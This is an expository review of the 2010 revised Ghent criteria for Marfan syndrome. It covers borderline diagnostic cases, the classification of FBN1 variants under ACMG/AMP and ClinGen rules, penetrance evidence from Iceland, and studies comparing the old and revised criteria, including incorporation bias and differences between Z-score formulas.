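Rules 1 and 4 do not apply because they require a displaced lens, and the patient's score is one point short of the 7 that rule 3 requires. Without a gene test, the patient does not have Marfan syndrome under the 2010 criteria. If sequencing finds a causal FBN1 variant, the patient meets rule 2. But an echocardiogram that shows a prolapsed mitral valve would also establish the diagnosis without a gene test, because it raises the score to 7 and satisfies rule 3, as long as the doctor has excluded similar disorders.

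Suppose the Z-score is 1.8 and the patient has a causal variant. The patient meets neither rule 2 nor rule 3 because the aorta is not wide enough, and a prolapsed valve no longer helps them qualify. They are classed as having the MASS phenotype, named after the mitral valve, aorta, skin and skeleton. This category covers people with a Z-score below 2, a systemic score of at least 5 with at least one skeletal feature, and no displaced lens.

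| Aortic Z-score | Systemic score | FBN1 result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 6 | Not tested | No diagnosis |
| 2.4 | 6 | Causal variant | Marfan syndrome (rule 2) |
| 2.4 | 7 | Not tested | Marfan syndrome (rule 3) |
| 2.4 | 7 | Negative | Marfan syndrome (rule 3) |
| 1.8 | 6 | Causal variant | MASS phenotype |
| 1.8 | 7 | Causal variant | MASS phenotype |

The gap between the two Z-scores is small, less than 2 millimetres of aorta if the standard deviation for people of this size is 3 millimetres. A doctor should also check where the list of signs comes from. Pollock and colleagues print a version of the systemic score that leaves out mitral valve prolapse, so its items add up to 19 and the first patient would stay at 6 points.

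The first row of the table shows a gap in the criteria. The patient with a Z-score of 2.4 and a systemic score of 6 has a widened aorta, which rules out the MASS phenotype, and none of the panel's other categories for adults who fall short of a diagnosis applies either. The panel expected that a few patients would remain hard to classify. A 2026 case report, *Spontaneous Vertebral Artery Dissection as the Heralding Manifestation*, describes one such patient, a young adult who had a stroke after an artery in the neck tore. The patient had a Z-score of 2.53 and a systemic score of 5. The doctors arranged a gene test and an eye examination, but the patient did not return for them. They diagnosed "clinically probable" Marfan syndrome, a category that the 2010 criteria do not contain. If a scan had shown dural ectasia, it would have added the two missing points.

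For the patient with a Z-score of 1.8, the MASS label may be temporary. Loeys and colleagues warn that someone with the MASS phenotype and an FBN1 mutation could develop Marfan syndrome, and that nobody knows how often this happens. *The new Ghent criteria for Marfan syndrome* (2012) applied the rules to 1,009 people with FBN1 mutations and found that 17 percent did not qualify. Half of the group were under 29 at their last examination, so some of that 17 percent may qualify later.

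A patient's diagnosis can also change without any change in their body. An adult with a displaced lens, a normal aorta and an FBN1 variant that nobody has yet linked to aneurysms is diagnosed with "ectopia lentis syndrome". If doctors later find the same variant in someone else who has an aortic aneurysm, rule 4 applies and the first patient's diagnosis becomes Marfan syndrome.

### Patients under 20

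Children are harder to classify because the signs may not have appeared yet. Muiño-Mosquera and colleagues, whose statement still uses the 2010 criteria for diagnosis, note that the systemic signs can be faint or absent in very young children, and that 20 to 25 percent of affected children have no widening of the aortic root.

The panel created two provisional categories for this age group. A young person with a causal FBN1 variant and an aortic Z-score below 3 has "potential Marfan syndrome" until the score reaches 3. A young person with suggestive signs but no known variant has a "non-specific connective tissue disorder" until a scan shows a Z-score of 3 or more. The panel also ruled out a formal diagnosis of ectopia lentis syndrome before the age of 20, because doctors might otherwise stop monitoring the aorta too soon.

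The paper gives two different thresholds for some of these patients. Suppose a 15-year-old has a causal variant, a systemic score of 4, a Z-score of 2.4 and no family history. This is Marfan syndrome according to the box that summarizes the seven rules, because rule 2 requires a Z-score of only 2 and has no age limit. But it is only potential Marfan syndrome according to the main text, which applies a threshold of 3 to young carriers with or without a family history. The box applies the higher threshold only in rule 7, to young people with an affected relative.

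If doctors follow the box to the letter, a 15-year-old with the same findings and an affected mother would come under the rules for relatives and fail rule 7, because 2.4 is below 3. This child has the stronger case but would go without the diagnosis that the other child received. The main text avoids this by treating both as potential cases, so it is probably closer to what the panel intended. But the Marfan Foundation and Pollock and colleagues both reproduce the thresholds in the box, and a doctor who relies on either summary would not learn of the conflict.

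A higher threshold for children reduces false alarms. Only one or two healthy children in 1,000 have a Z-score above 3, compared with about 23 above 2. That protection matters most when there is no other evidence of the disease. In a child already known to carry a causal variant, a wide aorta is much less likely to be a coincidence, and the higher threshold mainly postpones the diagnosis.

How long it postpones the label depends partly on the reference chart. Muiño-Mosquera and colleagues list eight published ways to calculate a child's Z-score and warn that they give different results. The method they recommend for scans taken while the heart contracts may give higher values than others, so a change of chart could turn a potential case into a definite one. They advise doctors to use the same method at every visit.

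### Later but safer

The panel expected its rules to delay some diagnoses. It defended the delay by arguing that a mistaken diagnosis can have consequences that are hard to undo, such as a decision not to have children, while a late one need not do much harm if doctors keep watching the patient. The paper therefore recommends a yearly echocardiogram for people under 20 who have suggestive signs but a healthy heart and aorta, and at least a yearly one for people who have just received the diagnosis. It also recommends yearly heart scans for adults with the MASS phenotype or ectopia lentis syndrome. *Kid-Short Marfan Score (Kid-SMS) Is a Useful Diagnostic Tool* (2015) similarly recommends following children up until a definite answer is possible, to protect them from the stigma of a false diagnosis.

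This defence works better for scans than for drugs. Loeys and colleagues recommend that doctors consider beta-blockers, which reduce strain on the aorta, for every patient with Marfan syndrome, including children. For children with potential Marfan syndrome, they recommend careful follow-up and do not mention drugs. A child whose aorta takes several years to reach a Z-score of 3 could therefore wait that long for treatment, unless the doctor decides to start earlier.

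The Marfan Foundation describes the trade-off less accurately than the panel did. The Foundation's website has the new criteria delaying a definitive diagnosis but lowering the risk of a "premature or missed diagnosis", whereas the panel wrote "premature or misdiagnosis". The panel accepted delay to avoid giving people the label wrongly or too early, and waiting for more evidence does not reduce the number of missed cases.

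Critics feared that the revised criteria would miss cases. One was Judith Desrosiers, a patient in Britain, whose letter to the journal was posted as *Patient’s perspective on the revised Ghent nosology for Mafan syndrome* (BMJ, 2011). The panel had listed trouble with insurance and decisions about having children among the harms of a wrong diagnosis. Desrosiers replied that going unrecognized had caused her the same kinds of harm. An insurer had treated her as a fraud, and she and her son had nearly died in childbirth. Because she was adopted and had no known family history, she would have had to qualify under the stricter rules 1 to 4, and the loose joints she described as her main problem no longer earned any points. Her letter is one person's account, and she blames poorly trained doctors as much as cautious criteria, but it describes the harms of a missed diagnosis, which the panel's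 list had left out.

Radonic and colleagues reassessed 180 adults, and 13 lost the diagnosis because their Z-scores were below 2, although six of those 13 had an aortic root more than 40 millimetres wide. They suspected that the Z-score formula overestimated the normal width of the aorta in large people, and so made a dangerously wide one look normal. According to the 2015 review, better reference charts later fixed this problem. In all, 16 patients lost the diagnosis, and nine of them fitted no alternative category, so the panel's follow-up advice for those categories did not cover them.

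There is little direct evidence on whether the 2010 criteria delayed diagnosis. *Prevalence, incidence, and age at diagnosis in Marfan Syndrome*, which used Danish health records from 1977 to 2014, found a median age at diagnosis of 19. That age rose over the period, but changes in the criteria did not appear to affect it. Only about four of the 37 years came after the 2010 revision, too few to rule out a delay of a year or two.

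## Deciding what counts as a positive genetic test

Two of the seven rules in the 2010 Ghent criteria depend on a causal FBN1 variant, but sequencing alone does not show whether a variant is causal. It lists the places where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence, and many of those differences are harmless. The panel that gave the gene test more weight therefore also had to write criteria for which variants count as causal.

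Some variants are much easier to judge than others. A gene-disabling variant, which stops the cell from making a complete protein, is almost always harmful. A missense variant, which swaps one of the protein's 2,871 amino acids for another, may do great damage or none. Klemenzdottir and colleagues report that in April 2021 the public database ClinVar listed 99 percent of gene-disabling FBN1 variants as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic, but only 45 percent of missense variants. Laboratories cannot ignore missense variants, because they make up 43 percent of the FBN1 variants researchers have reported as harmful.

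### The 2010 list

A box in the paper by Loeys and colleagues gives four grounds for accepting a variant as causal, any one of which is enough:

1. Earlier research has shown the variant passing through a family together with Marfan syndrome.
2. The variant is new in the patient, the parents are healthy, a test has confirmed paternity, and the variant is of a type that usually damages the protein. These types are a premature stop signal, an insertion or deletion, a splicing fault (an error in how the cell joins the gene's coding stretches), the gain or loss of the amino acid cysteine, and a change to certain amino acids that help the protein bind calcium.
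3. The variant is some other missense change and is absent from 400 chromosomes of people with the same ethnic background. If the patient has affected relatives, it should also follow the disease through the family where possible.
4. Genetic markers around FBN1 follow the disease through at least six transmissions from parent to child, even if nobody has found the variant itself.

The paternity test is needed because a variant that looks new may have come from an untested, healthy biological father. The fourth ground allows a 1 in 64 (½⁶) chance of coincidence. That is a lod score of 1.8, compared with 3.9 in the 1991 study that linked the disease to the gene. The lower threshold is reasonable because researchers knew by 2010 that FBN1 variants cause the syndrome.

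The third ground is the weakest. If a fraction f of all chromosomes carry a harmless variant, then:

Chance that the variant is absent from 400 chromosomes = (1 − f)⁴⁰⁰

A variant on one chromosome in 1,000 has a 67 percent chance of passing the check. About one person in 500 carries such a variant, ten times as many as have Marfan syndrome, so it is very unlikely to cause the disease. A search of the 35,712 genomes in the Icelandic survey would almost certainly find the variant.

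The main text of the 2010 paper is stricter than the box. For a patient without affected relatives, an ordinary missense variant is enough under the criteria in the box if it is absent from the 400 chromosomes. The main text instead requires proof that the variant is new in the patient, which is much better evidence.

### From two classes to five

In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published the ACMG/AMP guideline, a system for classifying variants in any gene. Its five classes are pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A "variant of uncertain significance" has evidence too weak or contradictory to support a decision. It does not count as a causal variant or as a weak positive result.

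The guideline grades each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. A later version converts these grades into 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, with negative points for evidence that a variant is harmless.

| Total points | Class |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance |
| −1 to −6 | Likely benign |
| −7 or less | Benign |

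The points measure the odds that a variant is harmful on a logarithmic scale. The scale starts from a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Six points raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Five points give 81 percent, and ten give more than 99 percent.

For example, *Functional analysis of a novel FBN1 deep intronic variant causing Marfan syndrome* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month-old girl with heart failure, an aortic Z-score of 4.48 and a systemic score of 10. Her variant was new, which is strong evidence (4 points). It was absent from population databases (1 point), and her signs fitted the disease (1 point). The team then put the affected stretch of DNA into human cells and found that the variant could make them leave out one of the gene's coding sections. They graded this as strong evidence too (4 points), which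 brought the total to 10. Four computer programs had predicted a different splicing fault, so the experiment also corrected their prediction.

A general system cannot account for the differences between genes. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), which organizes expert panels to interpret variants, therefore released rules specific to FBN1 in February 2022. Under these rules, two or three affected relatives with the same variant count as supporting evidence, four as moderate and five or more as strong. The patient's signs can also count as supporting evidence, worth 1 point, if the patient meets the 2010 Ghent criteria.

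ClinGen guidance of January 2024 raised that 1 point to 5 because about 91 percent of patients who meet the Ghent criteria have a causal FBN1 variant, so an unfamiliar variant in such a patient is probably the cause. A figure of 91 percent corresponds to about 6 points on the scale, but the guidance stops at 5 so that a patient's signs alone can never make a variant likely pathogenic.

### Seventy-two uncertain variants

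*Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* tested the effect of this change at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Between December 2015 and April 2024, the hospital sequenced FBN1 in 927 patients with suspected Marfan syndrome. It found pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in 323 patients and variants of uncertain significance in 84. Those 84 patients had 72 different uncertain variants, which the team classified again after reviewing medical records and published reports.

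| Rules applied | Variants upgraded to pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
|---|---|
| FBN1-specific rules of 2022 | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| With the 2024 guidance, only where a patient had both a widened or torn aorta and a displaced lens | 38 of 72 (53%) |
| With the 2024 guidance, wherever a patient met the Ghent criteria | 45 of 72 (63%) |

One of the upgraded variants came from a 23-year-old woman with displaced lenses, an aortic Z-score of 2.95 and a systemic score of 12. Under the 2022 rules, the variant scored 3 points, one because missense variants in FBN1 often cause disease, one for its rarity and one for her signs. The 2024 guidance gave her signs 5 points, which raised the total to 7 and made the variant likely pathogenic, although the laboratory had done no new experiment.

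The original evidence predicted fairly well which variants the team would upgrade. The team upgraded 25 of the 32 variants that started near the top of the uncertain range, but only one of the ten that started near the bottom. Twelve others scored low enough to be likely benign, but the team left them as uncertain because the evidence was thin or conflicting. The team was therefore readier to act on a score that indicated harm than on one that indicated safety. This is defensible because a false all-clear could end a patient's heart scans, but it means the figures show reclassification in only one direction.

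### The circle between signs and variant

Under the 2024 guidance, a patient's signs can supply 5 of the 6 points needed to classify a variant as likely pathogenic, and the variant can then count towards a diagnosis of Marfan syndrome. This apparent circularity usually makes little difference for the patient whose signs supplied the points, because she already meets the Ghent criteria without the variant.

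The 14-year-old boy described by Ramirez Gandia and colleagues, who has displaced lenses, a normal aorta and an uncertain variant, has the opposite problem. He does not meet the criteria, so his signs cannot add 5 points to the variant's score. If his aorta widens enough, they can, but he will then qualify through his lenses and aorta alone. The variant can help diagnose him before then only if evidence from relatives, other patients or a laboratory experiment supports reclassifying it.

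Reclassification matters more for other people with the same variant. One sample in the Seoul series, from a 56-year-old woman, arrived with a family tree but few clinical details. Her nephew had the same variant, displaced lenses and an aortic Z-score of 8.38, and his signs supported classifying the variant as likely pathogenic. Her brother's six-year-old grandson also has the variant, with a Z-score of 2.72. Now that the variant counts as causal, the boy fits the provisional category of "potential Marfan syndrome". This use of the evidence is legitimate because the nephew's diagnosis did not depend on the variant.

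That independence is less certain for three of the 16 variants that the team upgraded only because of the 2024 guidance. The evidence for these three was a published statement, without details, that an earlier patient had met the Ghent criteria. Both sets of Ghent criteria count FBN1 variants, so the variant may have helped establish the diagnosis that was later used as evidence for upgrading it.

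There is still a good argument for giving the signs so much weight. Suppose that 1,000 patients meet the criteria and 910 have a causal variant, including 50 with one that no laboratory has seen before. Suppose also that one in 100 of the other 90 happens to carry a rare harmless variant. Doctors would then find about 50 unfamiliar variants that cause the disease and only one that does not. (The 50 and the one in 100 are invented, but the conclusion survives fairly large changes to them.)

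The argument fails if the patient meets the criteria because of a different disease. A 61-year-old woman in the Seoul series had a Z-score of 7.93 and a systemic score of 7, and her variant was upgraded from uncertain to likely pathogenic. But she also had Turner syndrome, in which some or all cells lack a second sex chromosome. Turner syndrome can itself widen the aorta, and the team concluded that it was the more likely explanation, so the upgrade was probably a mistake. Hers was also the only upgraded variant that started near the bottom of the uncertain range. Other researchers have described patients with Loeys-Dietz syndrome who met the Ghent criteria.

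A harmless variant can also be mistaken for the cause of a disease when the test misses the variant that is responsible. This happened with the cystic fibrosis gene, where a variant thought to be harmful turned out only to accompany the real cause.

The team suggests reserving the 5 points for patients with both a widened aorta and a displaced lens, or first testing the genes behind similar diseases. The stricter version would have upgraded 38 variants instead of 45, a small loss for avoiding errors like the one in the woman with Turner syndrome. Evidence from people whom doctors did not select for signs of Marfan syndrome is even better. Klemenzdottir and colleagues found no significant link between an FBN1 variant previously reported as pathogenic and Marfan features among 63 Icelanders who probably carry it, and reclassified the variant as likely benign.

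### Negative tests in people with the syndrome

Sequencing finds a causal variant in a little over 90 percent of patients with classic Marfan syndrome. According to GeneReviews, a separate test for large deletions and duplications, which sequencing can miss, finds a causal variant in about another 5 percent. The detection rate is lower where the diagnosis is less certain. *Advances in molecular genetics of Marfan syndrome and related disorders* (Damoraki, 2026) describes a South African study of 14 patients with suspected or confirmed Marfan syndrome, three of whom had no detectable variant. Some patients with negative tests have a different disease, but others have an FBN1 variant that the laboratory missed.

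One reason is mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry the variant because it arose after conception. An ordinary inherited variant appears in about half of the DNA fragments that a laboratory reads. *Unsuspected somatic mosaicism for FBN1 gene contributes to Marfan syndrome* (Arnaud, Morel and colleagues, 2021) reports four patients whose variant appeared in only 18 to 26 percent of fragments, which suggests that roughly a third to a half of their blood cells carried it. A fifth patient had a deletion in some cells. Software designed to look for a share near one half may discard a lower share as noise, and older methods were worse at detecting it.

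All five had typical signs of the syndrome, and one learned he had it only after his aorta tore at 48. But the French laboratory had tested more than 5,000 people since 1996, so mosaicism probably explains few negative results. The laboratory may have missed some earlier cases, since it adopted the more sensitive method only in 2014.

Another reason is that many laboratories read only the edges of introns, the long stretches of DNA between a gene's coding sections. A variant deeper in an intron can also disrupt splicing. The Seoul laboratory read 25 bases on either side of a coding section. Its researchers cite two patients who met the Ghent criteria and whose causal variants lay 36 and 1,484 bases into an intron, too far in for the standard test to detect. The variant that Wang and colleagues call "deep intronic" was only seven or eight bases from the coding section, so ordinary sequencing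 could detect it, but it was difficult to recognize that the variant mattered.

*Utility of genome sequencing and group-enrichment to support splice variant interpretation* (2025) reports suspicious splicing variants in FBN1 in 9 of 703 British patients with inherited disease of the thoracic aorta, compared with 12 of 77,492 other people. The study concludes that these variants may explain the disease in about 3 percent of undiagnosed families. Experiments on RNA confirmed a splicing fault for 16 of the 20 suspicious variants, so even a strong computer prediction needs checking.

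### The undiagnosed carriers in Iceland

If a positive test always meant disease, researchers could count missed cases by searching for variants in the general population. Klemenzdottir and colleagues tried something close to this in their Icelandic survey. They found pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in 44 people, only 22 of whom already had a diagnosis of Marfan syndrome. The team sequenced 27 diagnosed patients in all, and the other five had no such variant in FBN1 or in eight genes linked to similar diseases.

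The researchers attribute the result to underdiagnosis. The country's 32 living patients with a diagnosis give a prevalence of about 1 in 10,000. Adding the undiagnosed carriers raises it to as much as 1 in 6,600, or 50 people in a population of 329,100. But the higher figure counts every carrier as a case. The alternative explanation is incomplete penetrance, meaning that some people with a harmful variant never develop the disease.

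If GeneReviews is right that FBN1 variants have 100 percent penetrance, all 22 undiagnosed carriers have Marfan syndrome or will develop it. But most of what doctors know about these variants comes from families who went to a clinic because someone was ill. Families with a variant that usually causes little trouble would seldom go, so clinic data probably overstate the risk.

The 22 undiagnosed carriers are a mixed group:

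- Eleven belong to one large family, descended from a couple born in 1838 and 1841, and share their variant with ten diagnosed relatives.
- Four carry a different variant that other researchers had already reported as pathogenic.
- Seven carry one of four variants that no earlier publication had described and that the survey classed only as likely pathogenic. None of the diagnosed patients had these variants.

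The case for underdiagnosis is strongest in the large family. Carriers there are on average about 12 centimetres taller than other Icelanders. Three had a widened ascending aorta, and one of the three needed emergency surgery after the aorta tore. Even so, the researchers know of no carrier who died from complications of the syndrome, and they describe the variant as relatively mild.

The seven carriers of the four previously undescribed variants are much weaker evidence. The researchers classified variants under the general 2015 guideline, using data from April 2021, before the FBN1-specific rules existed. If those four variants are harmless, 22 of the remaining 37 carriers had a diagnosis, or 59 percent instead of 50.

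The survey could not settle the matter because the researchers did not examine the participants and relied instead on hospital records and other existing data, which were often incomplete. Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*, measured how much such data can miss in 82 adults with harmful variants in genes for various treatable diseases. Diagnosis codes indicated disease in 39 percent of them, while a full reading of their medical records found symptoms or a diagnosis in 60 percent. Fourteen undiagnosed carriers then had an examination, and three were more seriously affected than their records suggested. Incomplete records can therefore make penetrance look too low, but even after the full reading, 40 percent of the carriers had no recorded sign of disease.

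Heart scans of FBN1 carriers elsewhere support incomplete penetrance more directly. Of 41 carriers in a New York hospital's biobank and the UK Biobank, 14 had a Marfan diagnosis or highly suggestive features. Of the 15 carriers scanned, only 5 had a widened aorta, whereas GeneReviews reports one in more than 80 percent of adults with the syndrome. This comparison has its own bias, since people with severe disease may be too ill to join a biobank or may have died young.

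Both explanations are probably partly right. Some Icelanders with Marfan syndrome have very likely gone undiagnosed, especially in the large family, but the survey does not show that doctors miss half of all cases. Under the 2010 criteria, a carrier with a normal aorta and normal lenses does not have the syndrome unless they have both an affected relative and a systemic score of 7 or more. The 22 carriers need heart scans and eye examinations before anyone can count them as missed cases.

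More people are likely to arrive at a clinic in this position, because FBN1 is one of more than 80 genes in which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends that laboratories report harmful variants even if they sequenced the patient for another reason. These patients have the gene test first and the examination afterwards. Many diagnoses still rest on signs, however. *Sex-Specific Cardiovascular Phenotypes in Marfan Syndrome* covers 783 adults with the syndrome seen at the Mayo Clinic between 2018 and 2024. Only 353 had a documented causal FBN1 variant, and the researchers confirmed the diagnosis in the rest from signs and family history.

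## Checking revised criteria without a reference standard

Soon after the 2010 criteria appeared, several research groups tested them by applying both the 1996 and the 2010 criteria to the same patients. This comparison shows how many diagnoses change, and often which rule caused the changes, but it cannot show which diagnosis was right because Marfan syndrome has no reference standard. *A comparison of the Berlin and Ghent nosologies* had the same limitation in assessing the previous revision.

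### The same patients under both sets of criteria

In *The new Ghent criteria for Marfan syndrome*, Faivre and colleagues studied 1,009 people with an FBN1 mutation, each the first in their family to come to medical attention. Under the 2010 criteria, 52 fewer of them qualified for the diagnosis than under the 1996 criteria, but about 150 (15 percent) changed category. About 10 percent lost the diagnosis because they had no widening of the aorta, and 5 percent gained it because they did. Since everyone in the study had an FBN1 mutation, the study can't measure how often either set of criteria wrongly diagnoses people without one.

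Radonic and colleagues reassessed Dutch adults who already had a Marfan diagnosis under the 1996 criteria, so their study could identify people who lost the diagnosis under the 2010 criteria but not people who gained it.

Two other studies avoided this limitation by including everyone who came to a clinic with suspected Marfan syndrome. *Analysis of phenotype and genotype information for the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome* (Sheikhzadeh et al., 2012) covered 300 consecutive referrals in Germany. *Diagnostic yield in adults screened at the Marfan outpatient clinic* (Aalberts, Thio et al., 2012) covered all 343 adults who visited a Dutch clinic between 1998 and 2008.

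| Study | Patients | Diagnosed under the 1996 criteria | Diagnosed under the 2010 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faivre and colleagues | 1,009 people with an FBN1 mutation | 894 (89%) | 842 (83%) |
| Radonic and colleagues | 180 adults already diagnosed | 180 (by selection) | 164 (91%) |
| Sheikhzadeh and colleagues, physical signs only | 300 referrals | 139 (46%) | 124 (41%) |
| Aalberts and colleagues | 343 referrals | 44 (13%) | 47 (14%) |

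In the German study, the gap between the two sets of criteria almost disappeared once the researchers added the gene results. Of the 140 people with a causal mutation, 126 then had the diagnosis under the 1996 criteria and 125 under the 2010 criteria. The gene result changed the final diagnosis of 22 people under the 1996 criteria and 32 under the 2010 criteria, as expected from a revision that gave the gene more weight. The 2010 criteria therefore depend more on access to the test. Sheikhzadeh and colleagues found the 1996 criteria useful where there is no gene test, and the 2010 criteria quicker and easier where there is one.

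Under the 2010 criteria, four people at the Dutch clinic gained a diagnosis of Marfan syndrome and one lost it. Diagnoses of mitral valve prolapse syndrome changed more, rising from 5 to 28, because the new criteria for it were easier to meet. These changes did not affect how the clinic followed its patients.

The 2015 review *Perspectives on the revised Ghent criteria for the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome* pooled the comparisons, except for the two that had selected patients by mutation or diagnosis. Among people with a causal FBN1 mutation, 90 percent met the 1996 criteria and 92 percent met the 2010 criteria. Among people without one, the figures were 15 and 13 percent. The review also reports that 245 of the 300 people in the German study (82 percent) got the same result from both sets. It concludes that the two sets perform similarly.

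### Why agreement is not accuracy

The two sets of criteria rely on many of the same signs, so both can lead to the same wrong diagnosis. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* cites a patient who met both the old and the revised Ghent criteria but had a form of Loeys-Dietz syndrome caused by a variant in the gene SMAD3. A comparison of the two sets would count this patient as agreement, although both diagnoses were wrong.

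There may be more such cases in the German study. Sheikhzadeh and colleagues classified each person by the gene alone, by the signs in the 1996 criteria, and by the signs in the 2010 criteria. All three classifications matched for 223 people. If the review's figure of 245 also refers to signs alone, the two sets of criteria matched each other but not the gene result for 22 people. The criteria may be wrong in some of these cases and the laboratory may have missed a mutation in others, but the agreement between the criteria does not help to distinguish them.

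Disagreement between the old and revised criteria is just as hard to interpret. The roughly 100 people in Faivre's study who lost the diagnosis all had an FBN1 mutation and no widening of the aorta. If Marfan syndrome is whatever disease FBN1 mutations cause, the 2010 criteria wrongly excluded them. If the diagnosis is meant to warn of danger to the aorta, as the 2010 panel intended, many of the changes were corrections (though some of the patients were young, and their aortas may widen later). More data of the same kind would not settle this, because the dispute is partly about what the diagnosis is for.

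Agreement between the old and new criteria shows continuity. The 2015 review argues that new criteria should avoid large shifts in who is diagnosed, and the 2010 revision did fairly well by that standard. But continuity can't be the only aim of a revision, because keeping the old criteria would achieve it more surely.

### When the gene is also the yardstick

The FBN1 test is not an independent reference standard, because both sets of criteria already count its result towards the diagnosis. The pooled figures of 90 and 92 percent were calculated using the test as the standard, which introduces an error statisticians call incorporation bias.

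Suppose doctors assess 200 people, 100 of whom have a causal FBN1 variant. Under the old criteria, doctors diagnose Marfan syndrome from physical signs alone. They still use that rule under the new criteria, but they also diagnose anyone with both a widened aorta and a causal variant. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | People | Diagnosed under the old criteria | Diagnosed under the new criteria |
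|---|---|---|---|
| Variant, enough signs | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Variant, widened aorta, too few other signs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Variant, normal aorta, too few signs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No variant, enough signs | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| No variant, too few signs | 88 | 0 | 0 |

With the gene as the yardstick, the revision raises sensitivity from 70 to 90 percent and leaves specificity at 88 percent. This comparison could not have made the revision look worse, because the new rule adds only people with a variant, and all of them count as correct diagnoses. A rule that diagnosed anyone with a widened aorta and blood group A would do equally well if researchers judged it by blood group. If 8 of the 20 added people had a harmless variant that a laboratory had misclassified, their wrong diagnoses would still count as correct.

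In the German study, 46 of the 140 people with a mutation failed to meet at least one of the two sets of criteria on signs alone. When the gene result was included, only 14 failed under the 1996 criteria and 15 under the 2010 criteria. Part of that improvement is probably real, because the test finds people whose signs are incomplete. The rest follows automatically from counting the gene twice, and the study cannot separate the two. A difference of two percentage points in the pooled figures is therefore no evidence that the 2010 criteria are more accurate.

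The dependence also runs the other way, because under the 2024 ClinGen guidance the criteria help decide which variants count as causal.

### What the 97 percent figure measures

Laboratories could find FBN1 mutations in up to 97 percent of patients who met the 1996 criteria. Loeys and colleagues infer from this that the criteria have "excellent specificity", but the figure is a positive predictive value. Specificity is the share of people without a mutation whom the criteria exclude.

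The percentage of people meeting the criteria who have a mutation can be very different from the criteria's specificity. Suppose that 100 people meet the criteria, and 97 of them have a mutation. If doctors also assessed 297 people who had no mutation and did not meet the criteria, the criteria excluded 297 of the 300 people without a mutation, and specificity is 99 percent. If there were only seven such people, the criteria excluded 7 of 10, and specificity is 70 percent, even though 97 percent of the people who meet the criteria still have a mutation.

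Studies that start from diagnosed patients, such as *Comprehensive molecular screening of the FBN1 gene favors locus homogeneity* (2004), can't be used to calculate specificity because they leave out people who did not qualify for the diagnosis. The German study included such people. Of its 160 people without a mutation, the 1996 criteria excluded 139 and the 2010 criteria excluded 141, which gives specificities of 87 and 88 percent. These figures are good, but "excellent" seems too strong. The true figures may be somewhat higher if some of the 160 had a mutation that the laboratory missed.

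Predictive value itself varies a great deal between groups:

- In Denmark, *Prevalence, incidence, and age at diagnosis in Marfan Syndrome* found a causal mutation in 193 of 196 tested patients who met the 2010 criteria (98 percent). A positive result could itself complete the diagnosis in these patients, which pushes the figure up.
- At the Dutch clinic, the figure was 77 percent under both sets of criteria.
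- In Mexico, *The usefulness of the genetic panel in the classification and refinement* found an FBN1 mutation in 53 of 75 people whom doctors had initially classed as having Marfan syndrome (71 percent). Six of the others turned out to have variants in genes linked to Loeys-Dietz syndrome.

Differences in laboratory methods, referrals and how strictly doctors applied the criteria could all contribute to this spread. The figure "up to 97 percent" comes from near the top of the range.

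### How the formula decides who has a wide aorta

Most of the patients who lost the diagnosis in Radonic's study did so because of their Z-scores, and the formula used to calculate the scores contributed to these losses.

*A clinical appraisal of different Z-score equations for aortic root assessment* (2013) compared three formulas using 2,674 scans of 260 patients with Marfan syndrome. Under the classic formula, 35 patients had at least one scan that showed an aorta 40 millimetres wide or more but gave a Z-score below the cut-off of 2. Two newer formulas reduced that number to 13 and 11. The average score under the classic formula also fell from 3.60 before patients' 40th birthday to 2.17 after it, even though the average aorta was slightly wider (42.5 millimetres instead of 42.0). Patients with a body mass index of 25 or more had a median score of 1.78, compared with 3.00 for thinner patients,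 so a patient could in principle lose the diagnosis by gaining weight.

The study favors the newer formula that corrects for height, and the results on age and weight support that choice. The 40-millimetre test supports it less strongly because it uses the same width to mark a dangerous aorta in people of every size, and Z-scores were meant to replace fixed cutoffs of that kind.

Better reference charts have mostly fixed the problem for adults, but in children the formulas still disagree. Rutten, Aarts-Janssen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparability of different Z-score equations for aortic root dimensions in children*, applied four formulas to the same 100 children with Marfan syndrome. In the formula by Lopez and colleagues, d is the width of the aortic root in centimetres and BSA is body surface area in square metres:

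Z = (d ÷ √BSA − 2.06) ÷ 0.18

For a child with a body surface area of 1 square metre, roughly that of a nine-year-old, an aortic root of 2.5 centimetres gives a Z-score of 0.44 ÷ 0.18, or 2.4. The next table repeats the calculation with two other formulas that use the same measurement method, and adds the share of the 100 children who scored 2 or above with each formula.

| Formula | Z-score at 2.5 cm | Z-score at 2.7 cm | Children with a Z-score of 2 or more |
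|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersen | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Colan | 2.2 | 3.1 | 33% |
| Lopez | 2.4 | 3.6 | 35% |

The fourth formula, by Gautier, which requires a different measurement, gave 21 percent a Z-score of 2 or above. If the child in the example has an affected parent, the 2010 criteria require a Z-score of at least 3. With a root of 2.7 centimetres, the child would be diagnosed with Marfan syndrome using the Colan or Lopez formula but not using the Pettersen formula.

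Careless measurement does not explain the gap, since two observers who independently measured 20 of the children got closely matching results. Rutten and colleagues warn that switching from the Pettersen to the Lopez formula could multiply diagnoses by 1.75 (35 ÷ 20). Their estimate is probably too high, because many children qualify through a displaced lens or other signs whatever their Z-score. All 100 children in the study already had the diagnosis, and most had a Z-score below 2 under every formula.

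Muiño-Mosquera and colleagues recommend the Lopez formula for scans taken while the heart contracts, partly because it draws on 3,215 healthy children, far more than the other three formulas. They acknowledge that there is no consensus. Even specialists can mix the formulas up. Renard, Muiño-Mosquera and colleagues published a *Correction* in 2018 explaining that they had calculated the Z-scores of their 30 patients with a formula from 1989 instead of the accepted one from 2012.

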